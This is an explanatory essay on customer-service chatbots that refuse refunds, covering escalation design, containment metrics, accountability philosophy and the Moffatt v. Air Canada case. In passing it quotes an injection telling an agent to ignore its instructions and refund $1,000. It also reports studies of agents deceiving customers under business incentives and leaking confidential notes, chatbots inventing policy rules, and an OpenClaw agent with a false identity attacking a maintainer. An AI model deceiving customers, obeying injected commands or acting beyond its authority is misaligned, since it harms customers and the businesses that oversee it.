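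Next, Fin retrieves the order, including its dates and shipping status, from the shop's sales system. A short piece of code then compares the dates with the return period, which is also 30 days in Intercom's example. The request fails this check because the shop counts from the order date, which puts the customer on day 31.

If the shop counted from delivery, she would be on day 10, and Fin would ask for a photograph of the sole and analyse it. If the damage looked real and the refund was below a set limit, $100 in Intercom's example, Fin would approve it and send the money through Stripe, a payment company, without involving an employee. If the boots had cost $140, Fin would have collected the same information and passed the case to an employee.

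An agent can also pause for approval and then continue by itself. Intercom's *Practical examples of Fin Procedures* includes a refund check with a $500 limit. Above that limit, Fin tells the customer that her request is under review and asks an employee to approve or deny it. A person often does decide, but Intercom's *Human in the Loop approvals for Fin Procedures* describes a version in which Fin sends the question to another system at the company using Fin. That system can show the question to a person or answer automatically, and the customer can't tell which happened. If no answer arrives in the time allowed, the procedure ends and the case escalates. Intercom keeps no report of the individual decisions, so the company must log them elsewhere to examine them later.

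A shop can also put the spending limit outside the chatbot. Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals* explains how to require a second person's approval for refunds above a chosen amount. That limit holds even if someone tricks the language model with a message like the one in OpenAI's guide, which tells an agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. Such limits are older than language models; Microsoft's *Approve check and credit card refunds*, written for the 2012 edition of its business software, describes a queue where call-centre refunds above a threshold waited for manual approval.

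Finally, Fin replies. The rules in *trajectory-judge* let an agent tell the customer only what the records support, so a good refusal would give the 30-day rule and the date the shop counted from. Companies can also restrict what an agent volunteers. One of Intercom's sample instructions reads, "Never bring up a refund unless a customer mentions it first." An agent following it might tell a customer who writes only that her sole has come off how to glue it back on, without mentioning a refund.

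### Where a wrong refusal comes from

The customer reads something like "This order isn't eligible for a refund." At least four different problems could have produced that sentence.

| Source of the refusal | What happened at the shop | Who could correct it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy | The program correctly applied a rule that counts from the order date | Whoever writes the returns policy, or a supervisor who can make exceptions |
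| A missing permission | The order qualifies, but the agent has no tool for refunding it | An employee with refund rights |
| A wrong retrieval | The agent read the rule for sale items, or missed the record of late delivery | An employee who checks the right record |
| An invented rule | The model wrote that worn boots never qualify, which no policy states | An employee who compares the reply with the policy |

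Many service chatbots search a collection of help articles and policies, and the model writes its answer from the passages that rank highest. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), which describes a customer service system, reports a test in which a ranking program put the right entry first about 57% of the time. When a language model read the candidates along with relevant rules, the figure rose to about 81%, which still left nearly one choice in five wrong.

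A refusal can also rest on accurate but incomplete records. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (2026) contains a test case in which a customer looks like a fraudster because she has complained four times about receiving the wrong item. In notes stored elsewhere, a supervisor traces all four errors to one warehouse worker and tells staff to approve the refund and add a $50 credit. An agent that stopped at her complaint history would refuse an honest customer.

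Sensible engineering can cause the same problem. Gupta and colleagues recommend that a tool return only the fields the model needs, because dozens of irrelevant fields can distract it. If the shop's developers left out the delivery date as unnecessary, the model could not confirm that the boots came late.

Chatbots invent rules because language models produce plausible text, and a returns policy is easy to imitate. The error can favour the customer at first, as when Air Canada's chatbot gave a passenger a wrong rule about bereavement fares. A model may also have the right rule and still misstate it. In the simulations of *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), models first identified what a company owed a customer. Once they had a business incentive, some then made false claims in about half of the cases, while others almost never did.

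Safety filters are another possible cause. In OpenAI's guide, when a filter flags a message as unsafe, the system replies that it can't process the message and invites the customer to try again. An honest customer whose message set off the filter wouldn't know what to change.

Companies sometimes hide the reason on purpose. In a scenario from *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), a shop doesn't allow direct refunds to customers with certain risk flags or worrying notes on their files. The agent should tell them that their request needs specialist review, without revealing the flags. A shop has a reasonable motive for this, since a fraudster who learned what triggered a flag could avoid it next time. But an honest customer can't rebut a note that she doesn't know exists. (In one test run, the agent eventually disclosed the notes to the customer anyway.)

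The customer with the boots can ask for the exact rule and compare it with the shop's published terms, which might reveal that the rule was invented. She cannot check what the agent retrieved or which tools it lacked. Asking the chatbot doesn't help much, because its explanation is also generated text. Developers can at least make these errors rarer. Experts assessing a deployed support agent in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) found an error in 9.3% of its interactions, compared with 25.9% in the control group.

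### What a handover needs

Certain triggers make a chatbot hand a customer over to a person. The software company Twilio lists typical ones in *Escalate to human agent*: the customer asks for a person or expresses frustration, the chatbot has failed twice, or the conversation concerns a billing dispute or account security. According to Intercom's *Manage Fin AI Agent's escalation guidance and rules*, Fin normally transfers customers immediately if they clearly ask for a human. If a customer is only upset, or repeats herself over three turns, Fin instead offers a transfer, and does so only once per conversation. Companies can add their own triggers, including one that sends "VIP" customers straight to staff.

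Other systems make it harder to reach a person. A sample prompt in *CAPO* (2026) tells a service agent to request a human only if no combination of tools and permitted actions can complete the task. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, signs that a customer needs a person lead only to a proposal to hand over, which fixed rules accept or reject. A tutorial by the software company Salesforce, *Configure an Agentforce Service Agent*, has the reader build an agent that can't transfer customers to a person, though it recommends always setting up escalation in practice.

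*Act or Escalate?* (2026) treats the decision as a comparison between the cost of a mistake and the cost of an employee's time. If p is the probability that the agent's decision is right, c_w the cost of a wrong decision and c_l the cost of the employee's labour, the agent should escalate when

(1 − p) × c_w > c_l.

When the agent should escalate depends heavily on whose costs go into c_w. Say an employee's time costs $6, and the shop expects to lose $10 in future business from a wrong refusal. The agent should then escalate only if the chance of error exceeds 60%. If the shop counted the customer's $80 loss instead, the threshold would drop to 7.5%. Models also differ in how readily they escalate, and *Act or Escalate?* recommends measuring this before deployment.

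*SCOPE* (2026) counts an agent as having escalated only if it transfers the customer, opens a ticket for a human specialist, promises that a person will make contact, or links to an immediate live chat with a person. Giving a phone number, an email address or a link to the help centre doesn't count. This seems right, because a customer given a phone number has to start again in another queue.

A handover also requires an employee to be online. Intercom warns that otherwise, customers who ask for advice Fin isn't allowed to give, such as a medicine dose, get a refusal "with no fallback". *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at the Chinese online marketplace Taobao, in which employees put less effort into a chat when they took over only after the customer had become frustrated.

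The employee then needs a record of what has happened. The Letter Two's *Zendesk's New AI Resolution Platform Aims to Tackle Customer Service's Biggest Question* (2025) describes a traveller who rebooked a missed connecting flight through an airline's chatbot, then lost internet access. When he got back online, neither the chatbot nor the employee he finally reached had a record of the conversation. Current tools can prevent this. Twilio's passes on the reason for the transfer along with other data, and Intercom suggests a note with the order number, shipping company, expected delivery date and tracking status.

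The wording of the handover note can affect whether the customer gets the refund. An employee who reads "customer wants refund outside return period" will probably repeat the refusal. If the note reads "Customer says the period should start at delivery, and the boots took three weeks to arrive", the employee can see that the question is when the return period starts.

Finally, the employee must have the authority to decide differently. In Talkdesk's call-centre software, an administrator can grant permission to create a refund separately from permission to process a return with a refund, according to *Roles and Permissions for Retail Workspace*. An employee with neither permission can't refund the customer. Intercom's escalation rules can't be used to assign a case to a particular team or person, so the company has to set up that routing separately. If it doesn't, the dispute over the boots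 may go to someone who handles password resets.

### What the containment rate leaves out

Judging a chatbot by its containment rate, the share of contacts that never reach an employee, means counting customers who give up as successes. A hypothetical company receives 100,000 contacts a month, each costing $0.50 if the chatbot handles it and $6 if an employee does. The chatbot ends 70,000 of them, for a containment rate of 70%, but in 15% of those 70,000 the customer gives up with the problem unsolved. Handing these 10,500 customers over to employees would cost $63,000 a month.

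If every contact starts with the chatbot, the company spends $50,000 a month on the chatbot and $180,000 on employees for the other 30,000 contacts. Using employees for every contact would cost $600,000, so the chatbot saves $370,000. Helping the 10,500 would use up about a sixth of that saving. It would also lower the containment rate to 59.5%, which a manager with a 70% target would have to explain.

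The actual cost would probably be higher, because the company can't identify those 10,500 people in advance. If another 10,500 customers asked for a person when the chatbot could have helped them, the cost would double to $126,000. Intercom advises companies to write escalation instructions for the narrowest possible situations, because it says most customers accept an offer of a human even if Fin could have solved the problem. Gupta and colleagues write that a company can usually raise satisfaction by sending hard cases and frustrated customers to people, but that this lowers the self-service rate.

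Leaving people without help also costs the company money, because some of them will contact it again, shop elsewhere or ask their card issuer to reverse the payment. In the short run, though, the company may gain more than the $63,000 it saves in wages. If it owed an $80 refund to a tenth of the 10,500 people, it would keep another $84,000.

Software suppliers have their own versions of the measure. Intercom's *Reporting metrics & attributes* counts a chat as an "assumed resolution" if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without complaining or asking for a person. A separate "deflection rate" also includes people who left after reacting negatively to that answer. In May 2026, a user of Intercom's forum objected in *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution* that silence doesn't reliably show that a problem was solved. Intercom reports how many customers return within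 one, two or three days, but longer periods may reveal more. In the Taobao experiment, 43% of chats led to another contact about the same issue within seven days. Employees handled most of those chats, so a quiet ending can be misleading after a conversation with a person too.

Redefining the resolution rate can raise it without helping any more customers. Intercom's *Update to Fin performance metrics* gives an example with 1,000 conversations. Fin took part in 750 and resolved 250, but the company's escalation instructions left it only 500 it had a chance to answer. Its resolution rate was 33% under the old definition (250 out of 750) and is 50% under the new one (250 out of 500). The change is defensible because Fin could hardly resolve conversations it had to pass on, but a manager who compared the two figures might think the service had improved.

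Zendesk, another supplier, started to separate "contained" from "verified" resolutions in May 2026, as *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) explains. A contained request ends without human involvement or follow-up, while a verified one also shows signs that the outcome was complete and satisfactory. The distinction is useful, but Zendesk's headline rate, which previously included only verified resolutions, now includes both. If Zendesk verified the invented company's 59,500 solved cases and counted the 10,500 abandoned ones as contained, the headline rate would rise from 59.5% to 70%. Zendesk charges only for verified resolutions, so it earns nothing from a customer who gives up, provided that the language model it uses to check resolutions judges the case correctly.

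### Making an objection count

Suppose the customer replies that her boots spent three weeks in transit. If the agent only reruns the date check, it will get the same answer, even if it interpreted her reply correctly. Her objection can change the outcome only if the shop lets the agent use the delivery date or the case goes to someone who can make an exception.

Spending limits won't bring her case to such a person. They exist to stop a company from paying too much, so they send large refunds to an employee, but not small refusals. A company has to add a separate step for those. The agent in *trajectory-judge* must escalate whenever a customer is ineligible. Similarly, one of Intercom's sample procedures, which covers subscriptions, tells the customer that she doesn't qualify and then passes the case to the support team.

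Sending every refusal to a person may be excessive. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that people who must review everything start approving it without proper scrutiny. It recommends saving review for decisions where human judgment would change the outcome, and giving reviewers enough context, a time limit and a backup colleague. A customer's objection is a fairly good sign that judgment might matter. If the invented company refused refunds in 4,000 contacts a month and a quarter of those customers objected, reviewing their cases at $6 each would cost about $6,000 a month.

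Reviewers would work faster if they knew why an agent refused. Under the *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent that can't safely proceed records a category, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on its authority, and the system escalates the case to a suitable person. If many cases fall into one category, developers may discover a missing tool or an unclear policy. The company could also show the category to the customer, whose argument would depend on whether the agent lacked evidence or authority.

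Labels can be wrong, so the reviewer also needs the underlying data. Nubank's system logs the inputs, outputs and errors of every tool call, according to Gupta and colleagues. A similar log at the shop would show that the code had used the order date, much as a relay's stored waveforms show an engineer why it tripped.

An early offer of money can prevent any of this. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) found that agents handling simulated complaints often offered compensation before they understood the problem. A $10 voucher might end the chat about the boots, which would then count towards containment, while the shop went on refusing refunds for late deliveries.

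The shop would learn more by recording how many contested refusals its employees reverse, and why. If they reversed 300 out of 1,000 because the goods had arrived late, the shop could count the 30 days from delivery, and customers who never thought to object would get their refunds too.

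## Arguments: what a person loses when nobody can be argued with

If the shop starts counting the 30 days from delivery, the customer with the broken boot can get her $80 back without speaking to anyone. Some philosophers' accounts of complaint imply that she would still have lost something. More practical arguments concern people who can't switch to another provider, and organisations where nobody seems responsible for a decision.

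### Making a demand of someone

Darwall (2007), in *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, considers two ways of getting someone to step off your foot. You could grimace. If he notices your pain and sympathises, he has a reason to relieve it by moving. Anyone else who could relieve it has the same reason, and you need not have addressed him at all. Or you could demand that he move because he has no right to stand there. He can accept this reason only if he also accepts your authority to make the demand, and he is then answerable to you and owes you compliance, or at least consideration. Darwall calls this kind of reason second-personal because it depends on people being able to hold one another to account.

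Companies often set up their chatbots to detect frustration and respond with a transfer or a voucher, which treats the customer's displeasure as a bad state of affairs to be ended. But she could calmly say that the shop sold her defective boots and owes her a refund, and that would not trigger a frustration detector. Darwall's account also explains why a refusal can be a proper answer, since considering her claim already treats her as entitled to make it.

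P. F. Strawson's 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment* starts from how much people care about one another's intentions. If someone treads on your hand while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you will resent the contempt far more. Strawson calls resentment, gratitude and similar responses reactive attitudes. An excuse such as "he didn't know" removes the resentment, but you could still resent him on another occasion. "He's only a child" instead invites you to take an objective attitude, which means seeing him as someone to manage, treat or train. Strawson writes that if your attitude to someone is wholly objective, you may talk to him and even negotiate, but "you cannot reason with him".

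Strawson was writing about human beings, but a customer who keeps rewording a dispute until a keyword bot registers it is managing the bot in much this way. Strawson also observes that people sometimes take the objective attitude towards ordinary adults, as a refuge from the strain of dealing with them. A company would be taking that attitude towards its customers if it offered each complainant whatever was most likely to end the chat cheaply.

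People who want a human to argue with usually want someone who can be moved by reasons, feel shame and owe an answer. These don't have to go together. A chatbot that can look up the delivery date and is allowed to act on it may reverse a refusal when the customer says the order arrived late, which for a refund is close enough to being moved by a reason. The shop owes the customer an answer whether a person or a chatbot writes the reply. Shame is harder to replace, and it matters most when the rule is against the customer. An employee may be too embarrassed to quote the 30-day limit to someone holding a boot with no sole, and may ask a supervisor for an exception instead.

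*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes being answerable from being blameworthy. An answerable person can properly be asked for her reasons, and if they justify what she did, the question of blame need not arise. The customer therefore needs someone to give the shop's reasons and defend them, which doesn't require finding anyone to blame.

### What a chatbot's apology supplies

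A user told Microsoft's Copilot that an earlier wrong answer had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry, understood how frustrating this was and wanted to help make things right. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) compare such replies with twelve features of a full apology, which they take from the philosopher Nick Smith. The features include having the standing to accept blame, feeling sorrow, and committing to reform and redress. They find that chatbots do no better by this measure than a recorded message that apologises for keeping callers on hold.

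Smith's list describes an ideal apology, so a chatbot that falls short of it might still be able to apologise. Magnus and colleagues add that apologising is an act, like an umpire's call. They argue that it requires beliefs about oneself, and that a model doesn't acquire these by repeating other people's first-person sentences. This part of their argument is open to challenge, because philosophers disagree about whether language models have anything like beliefs.

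Their discussion of make-believe is more useful here. A customer can pretend that somebody asserted "the shop counts from the order date", which gives her a claim about the shop to check. If she pretends that somebody apologised when she reads "I'm so sorry", she can imagine things about the chatbot but learns nothing about the shop.

People may still respond to these apologies. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) points out that because the apologies are unscripted, they can include details of the situation and seem more like sympathy or an explanation than a recorded message. A customer may therefore leave the chat wrongly believing that someone has understood her objection.

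The missing parts that matter to the customer are redress and reform, and the shop can supply both. Strawson says that asking for forgiveness partly means repudiating the offending attitude for the future. If the shop pays the refund, changes its rule and has the chatbot tell her so, it has done most of what she could want from an apology. If it changes nothing, the next customer whose boots arrive late will get the same apology.

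### Scripted employees and uniform rules

One objection is that call centres often connected customers to a person who couldn't decide anything. In Darwall's terms, a junior employee reading from a script could recognise the customer's claim but had no authority to grant it. Replacing her with a chatbot then takes away less than the argument suggests, but the customer still loses someone who could understand a complaint that nobody had planned for, suggest writing to the complaints department, or tell her manager that the delivery rule was making people furious. How often employees did any of this is an empirical question. The argument from answerability applies equally to any service desk, human or automated, that offers no route to a person with authority.

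Others would say that arguing with employees was never very fair. It rewards customers who are fluent, confident and free during office hours, and an employee's sympathy may depend on the caller's accent. A program that applies one rule to everyone at least protects customers who would never have phoned to argue. Huang and Grote report that some scholars think demanding full explanations of algorithms is a double standard, because service industries and public bodies have never explained their ordinary decisions so thoroughly.

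The 30-day rule shows the limits of this reply. It treats every order the same way, but a customer whose boots arrive in two days has 28 days to find a fault, while one who waits three weeks has nine. Somebody has to be able to point this out to the shop. Fairness is still a good reason for the shop to write down any exception it makes and offer it to everyone in the same position.

Nobody ever bargained with a relay that cuts power to a neighbourhood, and few people would resent one. It acts without goodwill or contempt, and it never apologises, so residents at least know that nobody is listening. But engineers might show contempt when they choose which circuits to cut first, for example if they kept choosing the poorest district because its residents rarely complained. Residents can sensibly ask those engineers or the regulator for reasons, since both have years to answer.

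### Leaving and complaining

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, the people who deal with it can leave, which he called exit, or complain and try to change it, which he called voice. When people leave, the organisation can learn that something is wrong but not what. Complaining takes more effort, but it lets people explain the problem. Hirschman had been puzzled that Nigeria's railways kept performing badly despite competition from trucks. He concluded that the customers who would have complained most loudly had switched to trucks, and the railways could survive without their business.

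The boot buyer can shop elsewhere next year. That won't get her $80 back, but if enough people do the same, the shop may reconsider its rule. A household usually can't leave the grid. Even if it can choose who sells it electricity, the new supplier's power arrives through the same wires and the same relay. Leaving means moving house or paying for enough solar panels and batteries to do without a connection. So if a utility's service desk stops hearing complaints, its customers lose their main way to influence it.

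The contrast is less sharp in practice. Exit does little for a customer if every shop uses a similar chatbot, and Hirschman himself described competing firms that merely swap their dissatisfied customers. The family with the thermostat can leave the scheme and keep its electricity. Governments also set up utility regulators largely because customers couldn't leave, so a resident may have public hearings and a complaints office that have no equivalent at a shoe shop. These help her argue about the list of circuits, if she knows about it, but they help much less with a mistaken disconnection on a Friday evening, when she needs someone at the utility who can understand the mistake and reverse it.

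When some households supply their own power, those who still depend on the grid can end up worse off. The households that can afford solar panels and batteries may be the ones whose complaints a utility would find hardest to ignore. Hirschman described lazy monopolies that are glad to lose their most troublesome customers. One of his examples was an unreliable power company whose more demanding customers install their own supply.

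### When institutions need people less

Complaints work partly because organisations need the people who make them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies and governments serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking, boycotting and choosing what to buy. Companies and governments also need people as workers, consumers, taxpayers and soldiers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to pay for labour. If AI did most of the work, both kinds of influence would weaken together, even if the AI wasn't hostile. Strikers would have no leverage over an employer that could replace them, and people without wages would have little spending to withhold.

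Kulveit and colleagues' main precedent is the rentier state, which is funded by income such as oil revenue and can be less responsive to its citizens because it depends less on them. They also stress that officials use judgment when they apply laws, and that police officers and soldiers can refuse orders. They concede that automated administration might be more efficient and less corrupt, but argue that citizens could still lose influence over it.

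A worker sent to disconnect a home could refuse if he saw an oxygen machine in the hall. When a utility disconnects homes in batches by remote command, no worker is at the door to refuse. Similarly, employees who spend all day defending an unreasonable refund rule may pester their manager to change it, or quit. If a chatbot handles the complaints instead, the shop no longer faces that pressure from its staff, though it still needs customers.

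Households could gain or lose leverage over utilities. A utility that earned most of its revenue from data centres would have less commercial reason to keep households happy. But a grid with a lot of solar power benefits when households let it adjust their thermostats and batteries, and people who can withdraw from such a scheme have some leverage that they lacked when they only bought power.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but none that holds it back. He argues that they describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, although conflict and organised resistance have repeatedly changed how societies use technology. California's bill on access to human agents is a modest example of the reaction he has in mind. Kulveit and colleagues did anticipate that people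 might notice and resist, but they argue that companies would use their growing economic power to influence the governments and public attitudes on which resistance depends.

The argument is speculative as a forecast for whole societies, and the analogy between oil states and a shop is loose. The version about a single organisation is easier to test, because researchers could check whether complaints succeed less often after the organisation automates its service desk.

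### Where the responsibility goes

*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) traces the phrase "responsibility gap" to a 2004 paper by the philosopher Andreas Matthias. He argued that it is fair to hold people responsible for a machine only if they can foresee and control what it does. A machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its user could have predicted, so neither can fairly be blamed. According to *Guilty Artificial Minds* (2021), victims then do not feel that justice has been done.

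The relay creates no gap of this kind, because an engineer chose 59.3 hertz and the device followed the setting. The date check on the boots doesn't create one either. Matthias's argument fits better if a language model tells the customer that worn boots never qualify for a refund. Nobody at the shop wrote that sentence or could have foreseen it. But the shop could foresee that a language model would sometimes invent rules, and it chose to use one anyway. The shop should therefore answer for the sentence, even though it may be hard to blame any individual for it. A utility would be responsible in the same way if it let a learning system pick the circuits.

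The worry is more serious when nobody can find the owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) discusses autonomous AI agents that may have no human operator. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible however hard people try, because nobody in them can explain a decision, submit to judgment and bear the consequences. They drew up 20 diagnostic questions from 15 papers and 27 interviews, applied them to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions they test for. In the incident they examined, an OpenClaw agent with an invented human identity attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution, and nobody could identify its operator.

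A shop or a utility has a name, an address and directors. Nguyen and colleagues also say that accountability is impossible only while the arrangement stays the same. A shop can change its arrangement by appointing someone to hear appeals. They add that some organisations benefit from the confusion and present AI as objective to shield themselves, a point more relevant to customers.

People can also blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares some human operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that these operators absorb blame and protect the technology's reputation. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from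 another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Newspapers blamed human error, but Elish also points to the control room's designers and to managers who had skimped on valve testing and tolerated a filter that kept clogging.

When a relay trips, there is no operator to play this part. A dispatcher is more exposed to blame if she approves an AI assistant's proposal to shed load amid a thousand alarms, since her name will be on the order. At the shop, the employee who takes over from the chatbot may face the customer's anger, and perhaps a bad rating, for a refusal she had no power to prevent. Elish's argument is a reason not to rely on human approval alone to fix automated decisions. Without time, information and authority, the approver mainly gives the organisation someone to blame. Her argument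 doesn't excuse every operator, though. She accepts that the staff at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and a dispatcher who ignored a plain warning would also bear responsibility.

In his 2024 book *The Unaccountability Machine*, Dan Davies writes about decisions that nobody seems to have made. He calls the arrangements that produce them accountability sinks, and in an interview for Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025) he described the result as a decision with no identifiable human owner. Such arrangements don't require AI. In an example from 250bpm's *Accountability Sinks*, a couple agree to wash the dishes in alternate weeks. When one of them falls ill, the dishes pile up, and the other doesn't feel responsible because it isn't his turn. Working Library's *Accountability sinks* quotes what Davies calls the fundamental law of accountability, that people can be accountable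 for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it.

This describes the boot refund better than Matthias's argument does. The customer may be able to reach only people who can't change the decision, while the people who could change it never hear from her. In the blackout, the utility can point to the regional plan, the planners can say the utility picked the circuits, and the technician only typed in the number.

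Accountability sinks can be useful, however. If a dispatcher could change the list of areas to be cut off during a shortage, the mayor or the owner of the largest factory could phone her and ask for an exemption. A fixed list protects her from that pressure, and it protects neighbourhoods where nobody has that kind of influence. This is a good reason to keep the list fixed during an emergency, but not to prevent residents from challenging it a month later.

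A utility that is accountable to someone else may still give residents no answer. Nguyen and colleagues use a standard definition of accountability, in which one party explains its conduct to a forum that can ask questions, pass judgment and impose consequences. When a relay trips by mistake, the forum may be a regulator, and the utility may satisfy it with a technical report that no resident sees.

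### What makes a decision contestable

Well before language models, the legal scholar Danielle Citron examined these problems in *Technological Due Process* (2008), a study of American agencies that used software to decide matters such as welfare benefits. Programmers who translated rules into code could change them without anyone noticing, and in Colorado they had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the benefits system. Citron argued that notice and a hearing no longer protected people well when the official at the hearing trusted the computer. She proposed that systems keep an audit trail of the rules behind each decision, and that hearing officers explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result. An audit trail would help the boot buyer as much as someone claiming benefits, though the constitutional guarantee behind Citron's argument would do little for her because it binds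 public bodies.

Defenders of automation can reply that machines keep better records than people do. A relay stores its waveforms, while an employee who refused a refund by phone in 1995 may have left no record of her reasons. This advantage depends on what the organisation chooses to keep and who may read it. Abiri cites research showing that automated government agencies can leave records too thin for a court to review. Even a complete log doesn't help the customer if only the software supplier can open it.

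In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban treat contesting a decision as a right separate from any right to an explanation. European data protection law already grants this right for some automated decisions but gives little detail on how it should work. Kaminski and Urban compare existing dispute systems, including the American rules for challenging a credit card charge. They ask whether the law spells out the procedure or leaves it to the company, and whether it also sets standards for deciding who should win. The card rules are a useful model for disputes with a shop because they give the customer a process that the shop did not design. But even under detailed procedures, a company can meet every deadline with an automatic reply.

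Kars Alfrink and colleagues argue in *Contestable AI by Design* (2023) that designers should prepare for disputes before a system makes any decisions. Their framework includes safeguards against harmful behaviour, ways for people to intervene in a decision, explanations, a channel for requesting human review, and tools that let outsiders examine the system. This approach suits the relay better than an appeal afterwards. Without interrupting the relay, a utility could publish which load-shedding step each circuit belongs to, as far as security allows, take objections before it revises the list, and, after an event, report which steps operated.

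Freiesleben and colleagues argue that explanations alone accomplish less than many designers hoped. Suppose the shop's fraud model scores the refund claim, and an explanation shows that a longer history as a customer made the claim look less honest. The customer finds this absurd, and she may well have found a flaw. But the explanation describes how the model behaves for a range of cases close to hers, so it can show that the model is wrong about somebody in that range without showing that it is wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "somewhere contestable" if the model decides incorrectly for at least one set of data within a small distance of the person's own. To overturn her refusal, she needs evidence about her own case, such as a wrong date in her file.

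Huang and Grote reach a similar conclusion about explanations of what would have changed the result, because these are a poor way to detect errors in the data or the computation. They suggest letting people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions. The customer could ask whether the shop would have paid if the same boots had arrived in two days. Their proposal also weakens the charge of a double standard, since people could always ask a human supervisor a follow-up question.

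A suspicious explanation may still meet their lower threshold for a review, and the reviewer can then look for stronger evidence. But Huang and Grote note that the burden of finding an error in an individual decision falls on the person affected, who usually knows least about how it was made. In the case of the boots, the shop has had the evidence that matters, the delivery record, all along.

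## Case reports: customers against companies' chatbots

A tribunal can hold a company's failure to produce its records against it. This happened to Air Canada in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the best-known case about a service chatbot. Rivers (2024), the tribunal member who decided the case, sets out the facts in the decision.

### A bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that people who had "already travelled" could apply for the lower fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, using a refund form. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page of the website, where the airline stated that it did not consider requests made after the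 trip.

Moffatt also phoned the airline to ask how large the discount was. An employee said each flight would cost about $380 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars), and there is no evidence that they discussed applying after travelling. Moffatt then booked a flight out for $794.98 and, five days later, booked a flight home for $845.38. Moffatt applied for the discount on 17 November, the day before the flight home. Rivers doesn't discuss whether the second ticket might therefore have qualified even under the stricter rule.

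Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails until February 2023. Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply, and an employee conceded that it contained "misleading words". The employee also pointed to the link and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. Air Canada offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt says they did not accept. The airline had given Moffatt a reason, and an employee had understood the objection and admitted it was correct, but the airline still would not pay.

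Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which, according to the law firm Lerners, hears small claims of up to $5,000. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented Air Canada. Rivers decided the case on written evidence, without an oral hearing.

Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, although Moffatt hadn't used the term. Moffatt had to prove it was more likely than not that the company owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada owed the duty because it was selling Moffatt a service, and its chatbot had contradicted its own page. The airline argued that Moffatt could have found the right rule on that page. Rivers replied that it had not explained why the page deserved more trust than the chatbot,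 or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He therefore found that the airline had been negligent and that Moffatt's reliance was reasonable. On the loss, he accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price.

The case is famous for an argument that takes up one paragraph of the decision. Air Canada submitted that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but didn't explain why. Rivers interpreted this as in effect claiming that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that a chatbot is just part of a company's website and that the company is responsible for all the information there, so he didn't need to decide whether the chatbot itself could be to blame.

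Air Canada's tariff, which contains the contract terms for its flights, might have given it a better defence, but the airline described those terms without producing them, so Rivers found the defence unproven. Air Canada also gave no evidence of what the bereavement fare would have been. Rivers inferred that the airline would have supplied a different figure if it had one, and accepted Moffatt's figure of $380.

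Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, a total of $812.02. The damages look $20 too low. The fares, charges and taxes listed in the decision add up to $1,640.36 paid and $969.48 owed, but Rivers used $1,630.36 and $979.48. Readers can find these apparent errors because he published his calculations, which companies rarely do when they refuse a refund.

### How far the ruling reaches

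The order obliged Air Canada to pay Moffatt, who could have enforced it through the provincial court. Other courts don't have to follow the tribunal's decision. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, an email to fellow legal scholars, Steve Hedley called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a lawyer's commentary, describes it as an incremental step from earlier law on companies' pre-programmed tools. Air Canada never told the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so Rivers had no reason to consider whether an answer composed by a language model differs from one that an employee wrote and stored.

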